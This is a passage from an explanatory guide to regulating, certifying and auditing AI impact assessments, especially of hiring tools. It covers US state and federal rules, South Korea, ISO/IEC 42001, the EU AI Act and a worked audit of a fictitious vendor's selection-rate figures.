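The first argument for repeal is the burden of compliance. When Polis signed the 2024 Act, he complained of its "complex compliance regime", and companies strongly opposed it. Every client would have had to write an assessment every year, even if other clients had bought the same product from the same vendor. The attorney general would have seen the assessments only on request, so most would have gone unread.

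The new law also lets rejected applicants find out that a tool ranked them, correct the record and have a person read their application. This helps someone who ranks low because Pellworth's software lost part of their CV. An impact assessment might have recorded the same fault as a small percentage, without helping the applicant.

Individual rights don't help much with harms that show up only in groups. An applicant with a career gap can learn that the tool ranked them 212th, but they can't learn from their own case that people with career gaps generally rank low. Their data may be accurate, and the law doesn't require anyone to correct the score. Under the 2024 Act, the client would have had to look for discrimination before anyone complained. Most of the bank's applicants with long career gaps are women, so a competent assessor would have had a reason to check, even though career gaps are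 not themselves a protected characteristic.

The new documentation duty also limits risk disclosure to known risks. A vendor must disclose a problem it finds when testing its tool on disabled applicants, but it can avoid having anything to disclose by not running the test. The 2024 Act reduced this incentive not to test by also covering reasonably foreseeable risks.

Supporters of the repeal can reply that discrimination is still illegal. SB 26-189 divides liability for it between developer and client according to fault and voids contract terms that try to shift that liability, so vendors still have a financial reason to test. But that incentive depends on somebody suing, and a claimant needs evidence about the group, which the impact assessment would have contained.

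No client ever had to complete an assessment under the 2024 Act, so experience can't settle the argument. The objection to the paperwork was strongest for clients who would have repeated a vendor's analysis. Colorado could have answered this objection by requiring one tested assessment from each vendor and a short supplement from each client, but it chose to require neither.

### California: a signed summary

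California kept the assessment but limited what firms must submit. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026, require a risk assessment for several kinds of data processing, including the use of automated technology to make significant decisions about people without real human involvement. Significant decisions include those about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. A hiring tool is arguably covered if recruiters never read the low-ranked applications.

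The rules apply directly to developers. A business that uses personal information to train such a tool has to assess that training. If it supplies the tool to another business, it must also give that business the facts it has that are needed for the other business's own assessment. Article 27 puts no comparable duty on vendors.

A business must assess a new activity before starting it. It has until 31 December 2027 to assess activities that began before 2026 and are still going on. The first filing is due on 1 April 2028 and covers assessments from 2026 and 2027. After that, the business files by 1 April following any year in which it carried out or updated an assessment. An employer that adopted a ranking tool in February 2026 should therefore have assessed it before adopting it, but the agency may not receive a filing about it for more than two years.

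Even then, the agency gets little detail. The filing states how many assessments the business carried out and which categories of personal information they involved. It doesn't include the findings. An executive must also attest, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried out the assessments, and will probably want to see an actual report before signing. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full report, which the business must provide within 30 days. A client who hears that a vendor has "filed its California risk assessment" can't assume that an official has read the report.

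### US federal agencies: rules from the White House

The federal rules bind agencies, not companies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices and are supposed to stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet them.

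One of those practices is an impact assessment before deployment. The agency records the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a plan for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk. This process is closer to an audit than anything in Article 27, although the reviewer and the developers work for the same agency.

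Outsiders see much less, because agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses but M-25-21 doesn't require them to publish the assessments. An agency's chief AI officer can also issue a written waiver of a minimum practice, for example when following it would seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. These rules affect vendors through their contracts with agencies. The rules are also easy to change, and M-25-21 itself replaced a memorandum that was barely a year old.

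### South Korea: an incentive in place of a duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Businesses that offer high-impact AI in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loan decisions must manage risks, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records of these measures. The Act requires them only to "endeavour" to assess in advance how their products affect people's fundamental rights, and they don't have to file or publish the assessment.

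The Act only encourages impact assessments and certification, but vendors that want government contracts have a commercial reason to obtain them. Public bodies buying high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have been through an impact assessment. Under the Act, businesses should also try to obtain verification or certification, and certified products get a similar advantage.

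This could produce better assessments than a compulsory form if buyers read them and reward the good ones. It could also produce thin documents written to win the preference. Which happens depends on how officials compare vendors' assessments. Fines under the Act are unlikely to have much influence at first, since the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

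## Which standards can an assessment be audited against?

South Korea favours certified products in public purchasing, but a certifier needs requirements to certify a firm against, and ISO/IEC 42005, the guidance on impact assessments, has none. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), does set requirements for managing AI within an organisation, marked by the word "shall". ISO defines a nonconformity in that standard as the failure to fulfil a requirement, so an auditor would have none to report if a vendor skipped a step in 42005. If a product is advertised as "certified to ISO/IEC 42005", a client should ask which requirements the certifier used, because they can't have come from 42005 itself.

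Guidance can still become binding on a particular firm. The bank's contract could require Pellworth, the fictitious hiring-software vendor, to document every item in clause 6 of 42005, and the bank could send someone to check. Pellworth could also adopt 42005 as its own internal procedure. Under ISO's definition, a requirement can be an expectation that a firm has stated in its own documents, so an auditor of Pellworth's management system can hold Pellworth to that procedure. Awkwardly, this means a vendor with a demanding procedure can fail in more ways than a vendor with a thin one.

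### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a firm sets policy for AI, assigns responsibility, manages risk and corrects mistakes. Under clause 6.1.4, the firm must define a process for assessing the impact its AI systems could have on individuals, groups and societies. An assessment must cover the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of the technical and social setting. The firm must document the result and consider it in its wider AI risk assessment. Under clause 8.4, it must repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change, and keep all the results.

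Annex A adds a list of controls, ISO's word for measures that maintain or change a risk. Four of them, A.5.2 to A.5.5, cover impact assessments and partly repeat the clauses.

| Requirement | What an auditor might ask Pellworth for |
|---|---|
| Define a process (6.1.4, A.5.2) | The written procedure, with its triggers and the posts responsible |
| Cover intended use and foreseeable misuse (6.1.4) | The assessment of version 3.2, including what happens when recruiters read only fifty names |
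| Consider the result in the risk assessment (6.1.4) | The entry on career gaps in the risk register, and its date |
| Reassess at planned intervals and for significant changes (8.4) | The timetable, the release log and the assessments that match them |
| Keep the results for a defined period (8.4, A.5.3) | The retention rule, and the old assessment of version 3.1 |
| Assess effects on individuals and groups (A.5.4) | Test results by group, and notes of interviews with applicants |
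| Assess effects on society (A.5.5) | An analysis of what happens when many employers use the same ranking |

Pellworth has no measure of that harm, so it would find the last row hard. It could still conform by describing the problem in words.

A firm doesn't have to adopt every control in Annex A. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and justifies what it included and excluded. It can exclude a control because, for example, its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page for customers, notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". However, a firm can't exclude clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4. If Pellworth excluded A.5.5, it would still have to consider consequences for society under 6.1.4, and a good auditor would ask why it had excluded the control.

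Annex B explains how to put the controls into practice. According to Thamer James' *ISO 42001 documentation of AI impact assessments* (2025), a summary by a company that sells ISO 42001 services, the documentation should include possible misuse, failure points, demographic issues and the role of human intervention. But a firm being audited only has to "consider" the guidance in Annex B. An auditor who finds a two-page assessment with little on demographic groups can object that it is thin, but may have trouble naming a requirement it breaks.

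The standard also leaves the firm to decide how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can check that Pellworth recorded its 14 percent threshold for people with long career gaps, that it measures the figure, and that the designated managers approved the remaining risk, as ISO requires. The auditor could reach the same finding of conformity if Pellworth had set the threshold at 5 percent.

ISO does require a firm to design its risk assessments so that repeating them can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". An auditor could test for consistency by having two Pellworth employees rate the same system separately and checking whether they agree. But clause 6.1.4 has no equivalent requirement for the impact assessment, which feeds into the risk assessment.

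### Reading a certificate

A firm also chooses which parts of its business to certify. It sets the boundaries of its management system, and if they cover only part of the company, "organization" in the standard means only that part. Pellworth could certify the team that builds the ranking model and leave out its sales staff, who might be the first to hear that a client was using the tool to choose people for redundancy.

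The boundaries appear on the certificate. For example, the certifier A-LIGN issued *Certificate of Registration* (2025) to Automation Anywhere, a Californian company that sells software for automating office work. It is valid from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028.

Automation Anywhere's certificate covers the management system behind all the AI-based automation products the company delivers to customers, including AI agents, its own models and other companies' large language models. For those outside models, the certificate covers only how Automation Anywhere manages its use of them, not how their developers trained them.

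The scope then narrows to cloud environments that Automation Anywhere manages. A client that runs the software on its own servers should ask whether the certificate covers that arrangement. Only the San Jose headquarters is listed as a location, so a client might also ask how A-LIGN treated engineers who work elsewhere. Several departments, including legal, procurement and customer support, are listed as "restricted inclusions" without explanation. For an impact assessment, customer support is worth asking about because complaints about harm may well arrive there.

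The certificate cites version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, dated 4 June 2025, but doesn't list that statement's controls or use the words "impact assessment". A reader who knows the standard can infer that Automation Anywhere has a process for such assessments, but can't tell whether the company adopted all four A.5 controls, how many assessments it has carried out or what they found. A client would have to ask the company for the statement of applicability and the assessments.

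A-LIGN is blunt about products. The certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified, and the company may not put the certification mark on its products. (A-LIGN is less careful elsewhere. It cites a standard called "ISO/IEC 170201-1", presumably meaning ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.)

Marketing often blurs the distinction between certifying a firm's procedures and certifying its products. Google Cloud describes its cloud platform, Workspace office software and the Gemini app as "certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant", which many readers would take as a judgment of the products. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, described its own certificate more accurately, as "independent validation" that it had a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. But Anthropic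 also listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's elements. A certificate can support the claim that a firm has procedures for such testing, but it isn't evidence of how the models performed.

Certifiers return during the three years for surveillance audits. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained a certificate in November 2024 for four named services, including Textract, which extracts text from documents. A year later it announced a surveillance audit "with no findings". That result reflects well on the management system, but Textract could still misread CVs from some countries more often than others. The certificate also does little for an AWS client that wants its own. Amazon tells clients that they remain responsible for setting their own scope, putting controls in place and demonstrating conformity.

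### Who may audit

ISO/IEC 42001 does not prevent an unqualified firm from selling certificates. The main protection is accreditation, in which a national body examines a certifier's staff and procedures and recognises it as competent to certify against a particular standard. BSI (2024), a British certifier, announced that the Dutch accreditation body, the Raad voor Accreditatie, had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman, which certified Anthropic, is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. A client can check a certificate by looking for the accreditation body's mark and confirming with that body that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

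ISO published rules specifically for AI certifiers in July 2025, after AWS and Anthropic had already received their certificates. *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006) adds to the general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls the work an "inspection" or an "assessment". During an audit, it may point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. These rules stop a certifier from auditing its own work, but the vendor still chooses and pays the certifier.

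Each auditor needs an education equivalent to a university degree, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of audit training, and recent audit experience. ISO requires the team as a whole to know about impact assessment, data quality and bias, and specifically ISO/IEC 42005. This guidance therefore influences the audit through the auditors' training, which can help them ask better questions about Pellworth's assessment.

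One year of AI-related work is little preparation for judging an assessment of a hiring model. Team leaders normally need experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information-security audits suffice. Someone with that background should be good at checking logs and incident procedures, but may be less likely to notice that recruiters' past invitations are a poor proxy for good work.

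Before the audit, the certifier also asks whether anything will be unavailable to it, such as source code or raw data, and decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without it. If not, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. If the certifier decides it can do without the material, Pellworth could be certified without anyone outside the firm having repeated its tests.

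The UK government has been working on the wider AI assurance market, which includes firms that test models or look for bias, often without an agreed standard for accrediting them. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance that starts with the practitioners. The department planned to bring professional and standards bodies together to draft a voluntary code of ethics, develop a skills framework, and set out what information assurance firms need from the companies they examine. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, due to open to applications in spring 2026. The code may help good firms stand out, but because it is voluntary, it won't stop bad firms from selling audits.

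### NIST, IEEE and ForHumanity

The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Firms use it voluntarily, and NIST issues no certificates. The framework lists desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Some would be useful to an auditor. For example, one outcome under "measure" is that the firm has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results, which is more specific than anything in clause 6.1.4 of the ISO standard.

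NIST also provides a table that matches the framework's outcomes to clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it links the periodic review of risk management to clause 8.4 on impact assessments. A match means both texts deal with the same subject, but evidence collected for one may not satisfy an auditor working from the other.

With no official certificate available, private firms offer their own checks. Workday, which sells human resources software, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman and a separate check against the NIST framework from Coalfire. In its press release, Workday (2025) quoted a Coalfire manager who praised the company's "strong AI governance program" and the documents and evidence it had provided. An employer can get some information from these checks about how Workday runs itself, but needs test results to know whether the software ranks older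 applicants fairly. The employer should also ask which of the framework's outcomes Coalfire examined and how.

IEEE, an association of engineers, runs the CertifAIEd programme, which comes closer to certifying a product. Assessors examine an individual AI system against IEEE's criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. ForHumanity, a non-profit, drafts pass-or-fail audit criteria with the help of volunteers and trains auditors to use them. Auditors have less room to accept a vague document under these criteria than under ISO/IEC 42001, which makes ForHumanity's approach attractive for auditing an impact assessment.

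Pass-or-fail criteria may not show how thoroughly a firm did the work. If a criterion is that the firm consulted affected people, Pellworth might pass whether it interviewed 14 applicants or two. Clients and regulators also decide how much weight to give certificates under private schemes, and neither scheme gives a vendor the legal benefit of meeting a harmonised standard in the EU.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

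For most uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself before putting the system on the market. Pellworth would have to verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, check its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and confirm that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark. No outside body has to review any of this first, so the CE mark would be Pellworth's own statement that the tool complies.

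The provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, must use an outside "notified body" unless it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. AI that forms part of a medical device goes through the existing checks for those devices. In every case, a substantial modification to the system requires a new conformity assessment.

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. It gains its legal effect when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still show that it doesn't. This is called a "presumption of conformity".

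CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, but it changes less for someone auditing an impact assessment than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests by saying that it "changes everything".

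EN 18286 mainly concerns Article 17, which requires providers to have procedures for matters including design, testing, data management, risk management and incident reporting. If Pellworth followed the standard, it would have good evidence that it has and maintains those procedures, but it would not have shown that its training data suits Irish applicants, or that 16 percent is an acceptable result for people with career gaps. Article 17 doesn't require an outside certificate, so a vendor's claim to follow EN 18286 may rest only on its own judgement.

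The legal presumption is also limited. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes it as covering only those requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the cited standard addresses. These articles deal with the system itself, including its data, human oversight and accuracy, and do not include Article 17 on quality management. On this description, it is unclear how much legal protection a quality management standard gives a vendor, though it is plainly useful as evidence. CEN-CENELEC calls EN 18286 one of the first building blocks in a wider set of standards, which will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The risk management standard should matter more for impact assessments, because Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

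An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a vendor the presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited that standard. Much of the paperwork will overlap with that for EN 18286, so a certified vendor should find that standard easier to meet. But under ISO/IEC 42001, a firm looks for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives and considers the consequences for other people as part of that exercise, whereas the AI Act requires the provider to start with the harm to those people.

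EN 18286 is also a standard for organisations that provide AI systems, so it is little help with the fundamental rights impact assessment that a county council would write as Pellworth's client. An auditor of that assessment would have to take the criteria from Article 27 and from the official template once the Commission adopts it.

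## How does an auditor test an assessment, step by step?

AI auditors have no generally accepted procedure of their own, so some have borrowed one from accountancy. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts the financial audit into a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider decides whether a system meets written requirements. All six authors worked for BABL AI, an Iowa firm that sells such audits, so they know the work first-hand but also have a commercial interest in it. They require an audit to end in an outcome that a reader can act on, such as a pass or a fail, whereas an impact assessment can end in an open list of risks.

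### From engagement to opinion

Suppose the Irish bank wants proof that it can trust the impact assessment of Pellworth's hiring tool (both firms are fictitious), and Pellworth hires an auditor. The auditor first learns how the tool works, from a questionnaire or staff interviews, and agrees on the audit's scope with Pellworth. The scope might be the assessment of version 3.2 of the ranking model, as the bank uses it for branch jobs. If the scope leaves out the language model that Pellworth buys from a supplier, Pellworth can pass the audit even if that model is faulty.

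Next, the auditor needs criteria, which may come from a law, a standard or the bank's contract. Lam and colleagues want criteria to be public, and specific enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on each one. An auditor can check a criterion such as "Pellworth shall report the number of applicants and the selection rate for every group it tests." "Pellworth shall consider fairness" is too vague, since almost any document would satisfy it.

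The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international standards for accountants, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025) that suitable criteria produce information that is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. That guidance concerns sustainability reports, but Lam and colleagues list the same five qualities for non-financial audits in general. Criteria that compared only men with women would give an incomplete picture of Pellworth's tool, because the biggest known gap is between people with and without long career breaks.

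Pellworth then submits its claims, with evidence for each. The auditor has to break the assessment into statements that evidence could support or contradict. "The bank's recruiters read 50 randomly chosen low-ranked applications a month" is one, because there should be a log of those readings. The auditor forms a first opinion on each criterion and asks for more documents or interviews where the evidence is insufficient.

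Lam and colleagues treat verification as a separate step because a document can satisfy a criterion and still be false. To verify the document, the auditor might examine the original message logs or watch Pellworth's analyst repeat a calculation.

In what accountants call a direct engagement, the auditor tests the tool. In an attestation engagement, the vendor tests it and the auditor checks the vendor's results. Lam and colleagues build their procedure on attestation, which is efficient when the vendor already has an internal audit team. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may not judge them impartially, but concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. Their co-author Brown, BABL AI's chief executive, goes further in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (2026), calling direct engagements more thorough and stronger evidence of due diligence.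 That seems right when the client mainly worries that the vendor chose a flattering test.

The auditor will nearly always find errors, and has to judge which are material, meaning that they could reasonably influence a reader's decision. The bank would probably not care if Pellworth gave the wrong start year for its training data, but it might decide not to buy if it knew about the career-gap result and Pellworth had left that out. Several small errors can also be material together. Accountants judge materiality by the decisions of the report's "intended users", who here are the bank's managers. An applicant could care a great deal about an error that would never change the managers' minds, so the terms of the engagement should name applicants among the users if anyone wants the auditor to consider them.

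Finally, the auditor issues a report that shows whether Pellworth met each criterion and gives the overall outcome and a formal opinion. Pellworth may see a draft to correct factual errors. Lam and colleagues want auditors to publish at least part of every report, and to state what the audit left out and how much assurance it gives.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information, defines the two usual levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still raise readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount. The definitions contain no percentages, so competent auditors can disagree about how much work is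 enough.

A reader can tell the levels apart by the wording of the conclusion:

An auditor giving reasonable assurance would write, "In the auditor's opinion, Pellworth's test results meet the criteria in all material respects." An auditor giving limited assurance would write, "In the course of this work, the auditor found nothing to suggest that Pellworth's test results depart from the criteria in any material respect."

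An auditor could honestly sign the limited conclusion after looking at very little. For limited assurance, the auditor of Pellworth's assessment might interview the data scientists and compare the reported rates with those for the previous version, and would have to investigate further only if something looked materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must work out in advance where errors are likely and design tests for those risks. The IAASB requires a limited assurance report to state that its level of assurance is "substantially lower" than that of reasonable assurance. It also equates limited assurance with a review of financial statements and reasonable assurance with an audit of them, so a vendor that advertises an "audit" with limited assurance is using the word more loosely than the IAASB does.

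Both levels describe how thoroughly the auditor worked and have nothing to do with how good the product is.

### Is the assessment complete, true and sound?

Pellworth's assessment could contain omissions, false statements, or poor judgements based on accurate facts. An auditor needs different evidence to test for each kind of fault.

| Test | The auditor's question | Useful evidence | How the auditor can go wrong |
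|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Does the assessment cover every required item and every problem Pellworth knows of? | The criteria, release notes, complaints, incident logs | Checking only what is already in the document |
| True | Do the records and the tool's behaviour match each statement? | Original files, interviews backed by records, re-run tests | Accepting what staff say without proof |
| Sound | Are the reasons good enough for the judgement? | Written justifications, alternative tests, outside experts, interviews with applicants | Checking the arithmetic on the wrong measure |

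To find omissions, an auditor starts from records that Pellworth keeps for other purposes and looks for each item in the assessment, since reading the assessment alone won't reveal what it leaves out. If the support desk has logged complaints about CVs that lost text in conversion, and the assessment doesn't mention the problem, the auditor has found an omission. The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements, so this is as serious as a wrong number.

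To check whether a statement is true, BABL AI follows the US standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, where it applies. The standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Under it, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than second-hand evidence. Interviews with staff alone are never enough to support a conclusion that a control works. More evidence of the same poor quality doesn't help, so even if ten Pellworth engineers remember running a test, the auditor still needs the test file.

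The PCAOB warns that people may work differently when someone is observing them. A recruiter may well read past the fiftieth name with an auditor in the room, so usage logs are better evidence of how far recruiters normally read.

The PCAOB also distinguishes recalculation from reperformance. The auditor can recalculate the sums in Pellworth's spreadsheet, or reperform the test by running the original applications through the tool again. Reperformance requires access to the system, but it can reveal that the spreadsheet came from a different version of the tool. If the auditor picks twenty CVs because they look suspicious and the tool misreads ten, the auditor can't conclude that it misreads half of all CVs.

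Soundness is the hardest to test, because records of Pellworth's decisions can't show whether those decisions were good. BABL AI's criteria define a justification as a compelling reason with "normative force", not just an explanation. For instance, "recruiters read fifty names because fifty fit on the screen" explains the cut-off without justifying it. An auditor who checked only the figures would have missed the fault in the health-care software that predicted spending.

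In a hiring example from Lam and colleagues, a vendor notes in its risk assessment that candidates on the first page of results are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. The auditor reading the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the statistics, who can then ask whether the vendor's selection rate takes the first page into account. If the two work separately, each may pass their own part without noticing that the vendor measured the wrong thing.

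### Tracing one claim

Suppose Pellworth's assessment contains this claim:

> "Pellworth tested version 3.2 for unequal selection rates on 1,000 of the bank's past applications. Women's rate was 0.90 of men's. The rate for applicants with a long career gap was 0.80 of the comparison rate. No group fell below four-fifths."

Pellworth counts an applicant as selected if the tool puts them in the top fifth of the list. Under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline, a group's selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Brown notes that a lower ratio doesn't automatically mean a violation but calls for closer scrutiny.

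The auditor gets a fresh copy of the 1,000 applications from the bank, so that Pellworth can't have removed any, and checks the version number in the score file against the release log. The auditor then runs version 3.2 on the bank's copy and counts:

| Group | Applicants | In the top fifth | Selection rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 105 | 21.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 95 | 19.0% | 0.90 |
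| No long career gap | 900 | 184 | 20.4% | 1.00 |
| Long career gap | 100 | 16 | 16.0% | 0.78 |

The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group in the same comparison:

Women: 19.0 ÷ 21.0 = 0.90

Long career gap: 16.0 ÷ 20.4 = 0.78

Pellworth had reported a ratio of 0.80 for career gaps because its code divides the 16 percent rate for applicants with career gaps by the 20 percent rate for all 1,000 applicants, a group that includes them. Including them changes the ratio only slightly, but enough to move it across the threshold Pellworth chose.

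It is not obvious whether the error is material. If one more applicant with a career gap had reached the top fifth in place of one without, the ratio would have been 0.84. In a sample of this size, a difference as large as Pellworth's would often arise by chance. But Pellworth also found a rate of 16 percent when it tested version 3.2 on 20,000 applications. If about a tenth of those applicants had long gaps, chance is very unlikely to explain that result.

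The auditor also questions the choice of the top fifth as the cut-off. Pellworth's figure was nearly right for the top fifth, but the bank's recruiters read only the top eighth of the list. Of the 1,000 applicants, 125 reach the top eighth, including 9 of the 100 with long career gaps and 116 of the other 900. Those rates are 9.0% and 12.9%, which gives a ratio of 0.70.

The auditor's finding depends on what Pellworth does next. Suppose it corrects the ratio, adds the figure for the top eighth and justifies the remaining shortfall to the auditor's satisfaction:

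A pass opinion could read, "Pellworth's selection rates for version 3.2 meet the criteria in all material respects. For applicants with long career gaps, Pellworth reports ratios of 0.78 in the top fifth and 0.70 in the top eighth, and gives reasons that meet the criteria. The auditor does not certify that the tool is free of bias."

If Pellworth leaves the claim as it was, the error affects only the part about career gaps:

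> A qualified conclusion could read: "Except for the figures on long career gaps, Pellworth's selection rates for version 3.2 meet the criteria in all material respects. Pellworth reports a ratio of 0.80, but the correct ratio is 0.78, and it is 0.70 at the cut-off that recruiters use."

Now suppose instead that the score file came from version 3.1, and that the re-run of version 3.2 selected 115 men and 85 women:

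> Fail: "Every figure in Pellworth's claim is based on scores from version 3.1, so the claim does not describe version 3.2. Version 3.2 selected 23 percent of men and 17 percent of women, a ratio of 0.74 rather than the 0.90 Pellworth claimed."

Accountants call a fail an "adverse" conclusion and give one when an error is both material and pervasive. If Pellworth had refused to hand over the scores, the auditor might have had to "disclaim" a conclusion, which means declining to give one. Pellworth could then truthfully have told clients that the auditor made no adverse finding.

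The tool is the same in the pass and the qualified finding. Pellworth earned the pass by describing it more accurately. Unequal treatment would itself be a reason to fail only if the criteria set a limit on it.

### BABL AI's audit of Harver

New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a yearly bias audit, which BABL AI offers as a service. According to *BABL AI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the firm first questions a prospective client to find out whether it has tested its tool enough to qualify, and gives guidance if it hasn't. The client then uploads its evidence to an online portal. The auditors inspect the documents, interview staff, watch selected calculations and look at samples of the test data. Brown says an audit usually takes five to eight weeks.

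BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) covers a hiring platform from the software company Harver. The platform tests and scores candidates on personality, cognitive abilities and job skills. Harver tested it for bias in October 2025, using data from April and May, and BABL AI checked the results. The audit criteria required Harver to analyse selection rates by sex and race, to have someone accountable for bias risks who can influence changes to the product, and to complete a risk assessment. For each risk, the assessment had to identify who might be harmed, the severity, the likelihood, the source and any controls, and Harver had to justify the priority it gave the risk. On 4 November 2025, BABL AI gave Harver a pass on all three parts, based on procedures it had designed to give reasonable assurance.

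The platform recommended 88 of 95 men (92.6 percent) and 159 of 187 women (85.0 percent), a ratio of 0.918, which is well above the four-fifths threshold. But it did not recommend 7.4 percent of the men and 15.0 percent of the women, so women were about twice as likely not to be recommended. When a tool recommends nearly everyone, the ratio of selection rates will be close to one even if the ratio of rejection rates is not.

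An auditor should also question the threshold. Harver recommended candidates who scored at or above the 46th percentile, which should normally exclude almost half of them, yet 88 percent of this sample passed. The percentiles presumably come from a different population, and the published summary doesn't explain how closely the sample resembles the people employers will assess. Employers can also change the threshold, and BABL AI's published results cover only one setting, so an employer that recommends only the top tenth can't infer its own ratio from them.

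Some of the groups were very small. The platform recommended six of the eight men of two or more races, a ratio of 0.75. BABL AI's criteria required Harver to justify any ratio below 0.8, but the public summary doesn't include the justification. One more recommendation would have raised the ratio to 0.875, so a fail based on this figure alone would have been hard to defend. For the same reason, the figure is weak evidence that the platform treats this group fairly.

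A client can learn little about possible harms from the summary. As evidence that Harver had completed its risk assessment, BABL AI lists a document and spoken testimony from the chair of Harver's risk committee, but it doesn't publish the risks. Harver didn't measure the effects on older or disabled applicants, and BABL AI states that it did not certify the tool as "bias-free". New York's rule requires even less. Lam and colleagues point out that an employer can comply by having had the tool audited within the past year and publishing a summary of the results, whether or not the tool passed.

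### Peer review in Canada

Experts review Canadian federal assessments from Level II upwards, and they give advice rather than a pass or a fail. Under the Government of Canada's guide, a department can choose federal, provincial or municipal officials, academics, civil society researchers, vendors or other outsiders, or members of a government advisory board. Reviewers normally need five years of relevant work experience. Some should know the technology and others should know fields such as ethics, privacy or public policy, so the guide strongly recommends more than one reviewer even where the rules require only one.

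The department should exclude anyone with a conflict of interest it can't resolve, such as having helped design the system. The guide also warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. Departments can pay outside reviewers if the fee is fair and documented.

The department supplies the completed questionnaire along with documents such as the source code, the origins of the data, the results of bias tests, the privacy assessment and a summary of any consultation. If a vendor built the system, the department has to make sure the vendor's documents are available. The reviewers start with the questionnaire. If they find discrepancies that would require an updated version, they should stop the review until the department has dealt with them.

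Once the level is settled, the reviewers examine data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the choice of model. They also check whether the system is ready for real use and whether staff have been trained. They should have access to the model "where possible", but the guide doesn't require them to reproduce its outputs. A review can therefore find omissions and weak reasoning without verifying the department's test results. A careful department would ask at least one reviewer to re-run a test.

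The report lists the reviewers and the model version, and sorts the findings into major and minor issues. A major issue often requires substantial changes before launch. The reviewers can't block the launch themselves, but the senior official responsible for the programme considers their report and the department's response before the system goes live.

Before launch, the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. If it publishes only a summary, it should explain why, for example by citing security or a vendor's intellectual property. The department writes the summary in consultation with the reviewer, so it has some room to soften criticism. It doesn't have to publish its response to the review, though the guide encourages it to, so the public may read about a problem without learning whether anyone fixed it. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the whole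 review.

### Auditing from inside the firm

Outside auditors often arrive when a product is finished and expensive to change. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that a firm's own auditors can use during development. The method is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

| Stage | What the internal auditors do | Main documents |
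|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the purpose, the likely effects and the company principles that apply | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
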